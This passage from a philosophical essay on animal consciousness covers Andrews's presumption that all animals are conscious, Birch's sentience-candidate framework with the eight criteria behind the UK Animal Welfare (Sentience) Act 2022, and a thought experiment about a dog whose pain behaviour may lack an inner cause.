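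Respondents were also biased against animals. The less sure they were about a group of species, the less likely they were to credit it with emotions or consciousness. One respondent, who thought that only humans were conscious, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess," although answering no is also a guess.

A 2020 survey of philosophers, which Andrews cites, asked about cats rather than dogs. About 89 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that cats are conscious, compared with 84 per cent for newborn babies, 65 per cent for fish and 35 per cent for flies. Philosophers can't observe a cat's experience any more directly than its owner can. But if the remaining doubt were a good reason to ignore a cat's pain, it would be at least as good a reason to ignore a newborn's, since slightly fewer of the philosophers thought newborns were conscious.

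### Presuming that animals are conscious

In a 2024 paper in *Mind & Language*, Andrews argued that scientists should presume that all animals are conscious, instead of habitually assuming an animal is not conscious when they are unsure. They would then study how animals are conscious rather than whether they are.

Researchers already make this kind of presumption about some mammals. In 1990 Crick and Koch assumed that "higher mammals" have some of the essential features of consciousness, and thought it unprofitable to argue about octopuses, flies or worms. Andrews complains that decades of work on vision in people and monkeys have not produced a secure theory of consciousness. Scientists usually make progress by studying simple systems first. She thinks the nematode worm *C. elegans* might be a good place to look for the basis of consciousness, because it has only 302 neurons yet can learn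 and remember.

But a presumption isn't evidence. Suppose researchers presume that worms are conscious, find that worms learn by association, and conclude that consciousness requires nothing more than such learning. Their theory will then imply that worms are conscious, but nobody will have tested this. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a post on her website, Andrews accepts that further study might show that some species are not conscious. She hopes that scientists will look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour in the animals they study. That would help, but it requires a way to tell the two apart, and scientists don't yet have an established one for dogs, let alone worms.

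Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, answers part of this objection by distinguishing the hypothesis scientists expect to be true from the one most useful to work with. "All animals are conscious" could be a good working hypothesis if it prompted new experiments, even for someone who doubted it was true of sponges, which have no neurons. He admits that people who explore an idea may come to find it more believable than the evidence warrants. Other philosophers, including Mike Dacey and Sober, would rather have no default.

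The choice of default has little effect on what we conclude about the actual dog, because we have so much other evidence about it. For the imagined dog, though, the vet's report cancels the evidence from behaviour and leaves the owner with her initial estimate, so a presumption that all animals are conscious would decide the matter by itself.

### Precautions in proportion

Andrews offers her presumption as a way to do research, whereas Birch's precautionary approach is about how to treat animals. In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, he calls a creature a sentience candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and if people know enough about it to work out what might harm it and how to prevent this. A realistic possibility needn't be probable, but it does need the support of at least one credible theory and some evidence.

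Birch thinks that precautions for a candidate should be proportionate to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens should judge what is proportionate, because the answer depends on values as well as science. The panels would ask whether a precaution is morally acceptable in itself, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether it goes further than it needs to, and whether it is consistent with their other commitments. A rule that vets must offer pain relief after surgery would pass easily, but a ban on operating on dogs would fail because it would cause more suffering than it prevented.

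Sebo describes another method, which multiplies the chance that a creature is conscious by how much it could suffer. If an ant has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, and could suffer 10 per cent as much as a person, its worst apparent pain should count for about 1 per cent as much as a person's. Birch's approach has the advantage of not needing such figures, which nobody knows how to obtain.

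### Eight criteria and an Act of Parliament

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who drafts a law about sentient animals has to decide exactly which animals it covers. The British government faced this problem in 2021 with a bill that originally covered only vertebrates. It commissioned a team led by Birch at the London School of Economics to review the evidence on cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The team assessed about 300 studies against eight criteria:

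1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals in its own body change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs avoiding harm against getting something it wants.
6. It protects or tends an injury in a flexible way.
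7. It learns to associate harm with other things, and doesn't just become more or less sensitive to it.
8. It shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured.

The list deliberately combines evidence from nervous systems and behaviour. Researchers had been assessing animal pain with similar combinations since at least 1991, according to Heather Browning's essay in the collection by Birch and colleagues.

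Birch's team was confident that octopuses met seven of the criteria, partly because of Crook's experiment on pain relief, and called this very strong evidence of sentience. Crabs met five, which the team called strong evidence. An example of weighing harm against benefit came from Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, who found in 2009 that it took a stronger electric shock to drive hermit crabs out of a good shell than out of a poor one. Some other crustaceans met fewer criteria, often because hardly anyone had studied them. The team recommended protecting them too, because an animal may meet criteria that nobody has tested it for.

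The government followed this advice, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers cephalopods and decapods as well as all vertebrates other than humans. The Act provides for a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals as sentient beings, and ministers have to respond in Parliament. It doesn't make hurting these animals a crime. Dogs in England and Wales already had stronger protection under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it an offence to cause a pet unnecessary suffering.

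Both Acts define the animals they cover by biological group, so they would cover the imagined dog whatever the vet found, as long as it was still a vertebrate. The eight criteria might also make it too easy for this dog to qualify. It would weigh harm against reward, tend its wounds and learn from injuries as an ordinary dog does, and Birch's team counted meeting three criteria as substantial evidence. But counting criteria ignores Mckilliam's point that the vet's report can cancel this evidence.

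The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins (2026) points out in *Who is Conscious?* that computers already meet, or may soon meet, most of the proposed criteria for animal consciousness, including weighing one goal against another. The criteria are more useful for crabs than for computers, because nobody has discovered anything about how crabs work that would invalidate the behavioural evidence.

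### What the owner should do for each dog

Doubt about whether an ordinary dog feels pain is not a good reason to hurt it, though there can be good reasons, such as pulling out a thorn or removing a tumour. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance that dogs feel pain would still risk causing real suffering by withholding a painkiller to save its small cost.

Doctors have made this mistake with people. Until the 1980s, surgeons operated on many newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain and partly because they feared the drugs would harm them. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and two colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received the opioid fentanyl during surgery had weaker stress responses and fewer complications afterwards than those who didn't. The trial gave doctors enough reason to use the drug, even though it didn't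 prove that the other babies had felt pain.

The vet's report removes the owner's evidence that the imagined dog feels pain, but it doesn't give her evidence that the dog feels none. Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a creature lacks markers of consciousness. *Can a marker approach exclude?* (Branding, 2025) contrasts a "symmetry" view, on which such a creature probably isn't conscious, with an "asymmetry" view, on which we can't conclude anything from the lack of markers. Neither view clearly applies to the imagined dog, because it has every behavioural marker and lacks only the process that they normally indicate.

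Whether the imagined dog is a sentience candidate depends on what produces its behaviour. If it processes everything in a single mode that broadcasts information across its brain, global workspace theory gives the owner a serious reason to think it might be conscious. If it runs on a lookup table or is a puppet, none of the main theories gives the owner such a reason.

Even the dog with a single mode may not meet Birch's condition that people know what might harm it. If its limp is no longer evidence of pain, then for all the owner knows, the state that makes it limp feels pleasant. A functionalist would reject this, because the state plays the role of pain rather than pleasure. Functionalism is one of the main reasons for thinking that this dog feels anything, so the owner may as well also use it to judge what the dog would feel.

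She should therefore take out the thorn, which takes her a minute and might spare the dog a week of pain. If the vet has two injured dogs and only one dose of morphine, though, the ordinary dog should get it. Kindness to the imagined dog may also protect ordinary dogs. Nobody could tell the two apart on a walk, so people who got used to ignoring the imagined dog's yelps might well ignore an ordinary dog's too.

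### Where precaution stops

A critic could object that this reasoning has no natural limit. The owner has no positive evidence that the imagined dog feels pain, and protects it because nobody has shown that it doesn't. Nobody has shown that oysters, oak trees or thermostats don't feel pain either. The American psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn wrote in 1908 that "no one can prove the absence of consciousness" in even the simplest living things (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

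Sebo thinks that many kinds of things plausibly have at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, and that on some views this is enough to earn them a little concern. If any chance above zero were enough, the things that deserve concern might include plants, fungi, bacteria and chatbots. There are so many bacteria that even a minute concern for each could add up to more than anyone's concern for dogs. Such wide concern can also be very demanding. Some Jain monastics, whose tradition accepts a form of plant sentience, live on fruit and nuts to avoid killing plants.

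Birch's conditions set a limit, though not a sharp one. They exclude the thermostat, because nobody has any idea what would be good or bad for it. They also exclude possibilities that no credible theory supports, but people disagree about which theories are credible. Sebo notes that under some theories with substantial support, anything that processes information is conscious, and a panel that took those theories seriously would have to extend its precautions much further.

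The critic is right about some of the imagined dogs. If the dog is a puppet or runs on a lookup table, its owner has hardly more reason to worry about its paw than about a thermostat. She has more reason to worry about the dog with a single mode of processing, because that dog might be conscious according to a theory supported by real evidence, and because the vet could be wrong about which differences matter.
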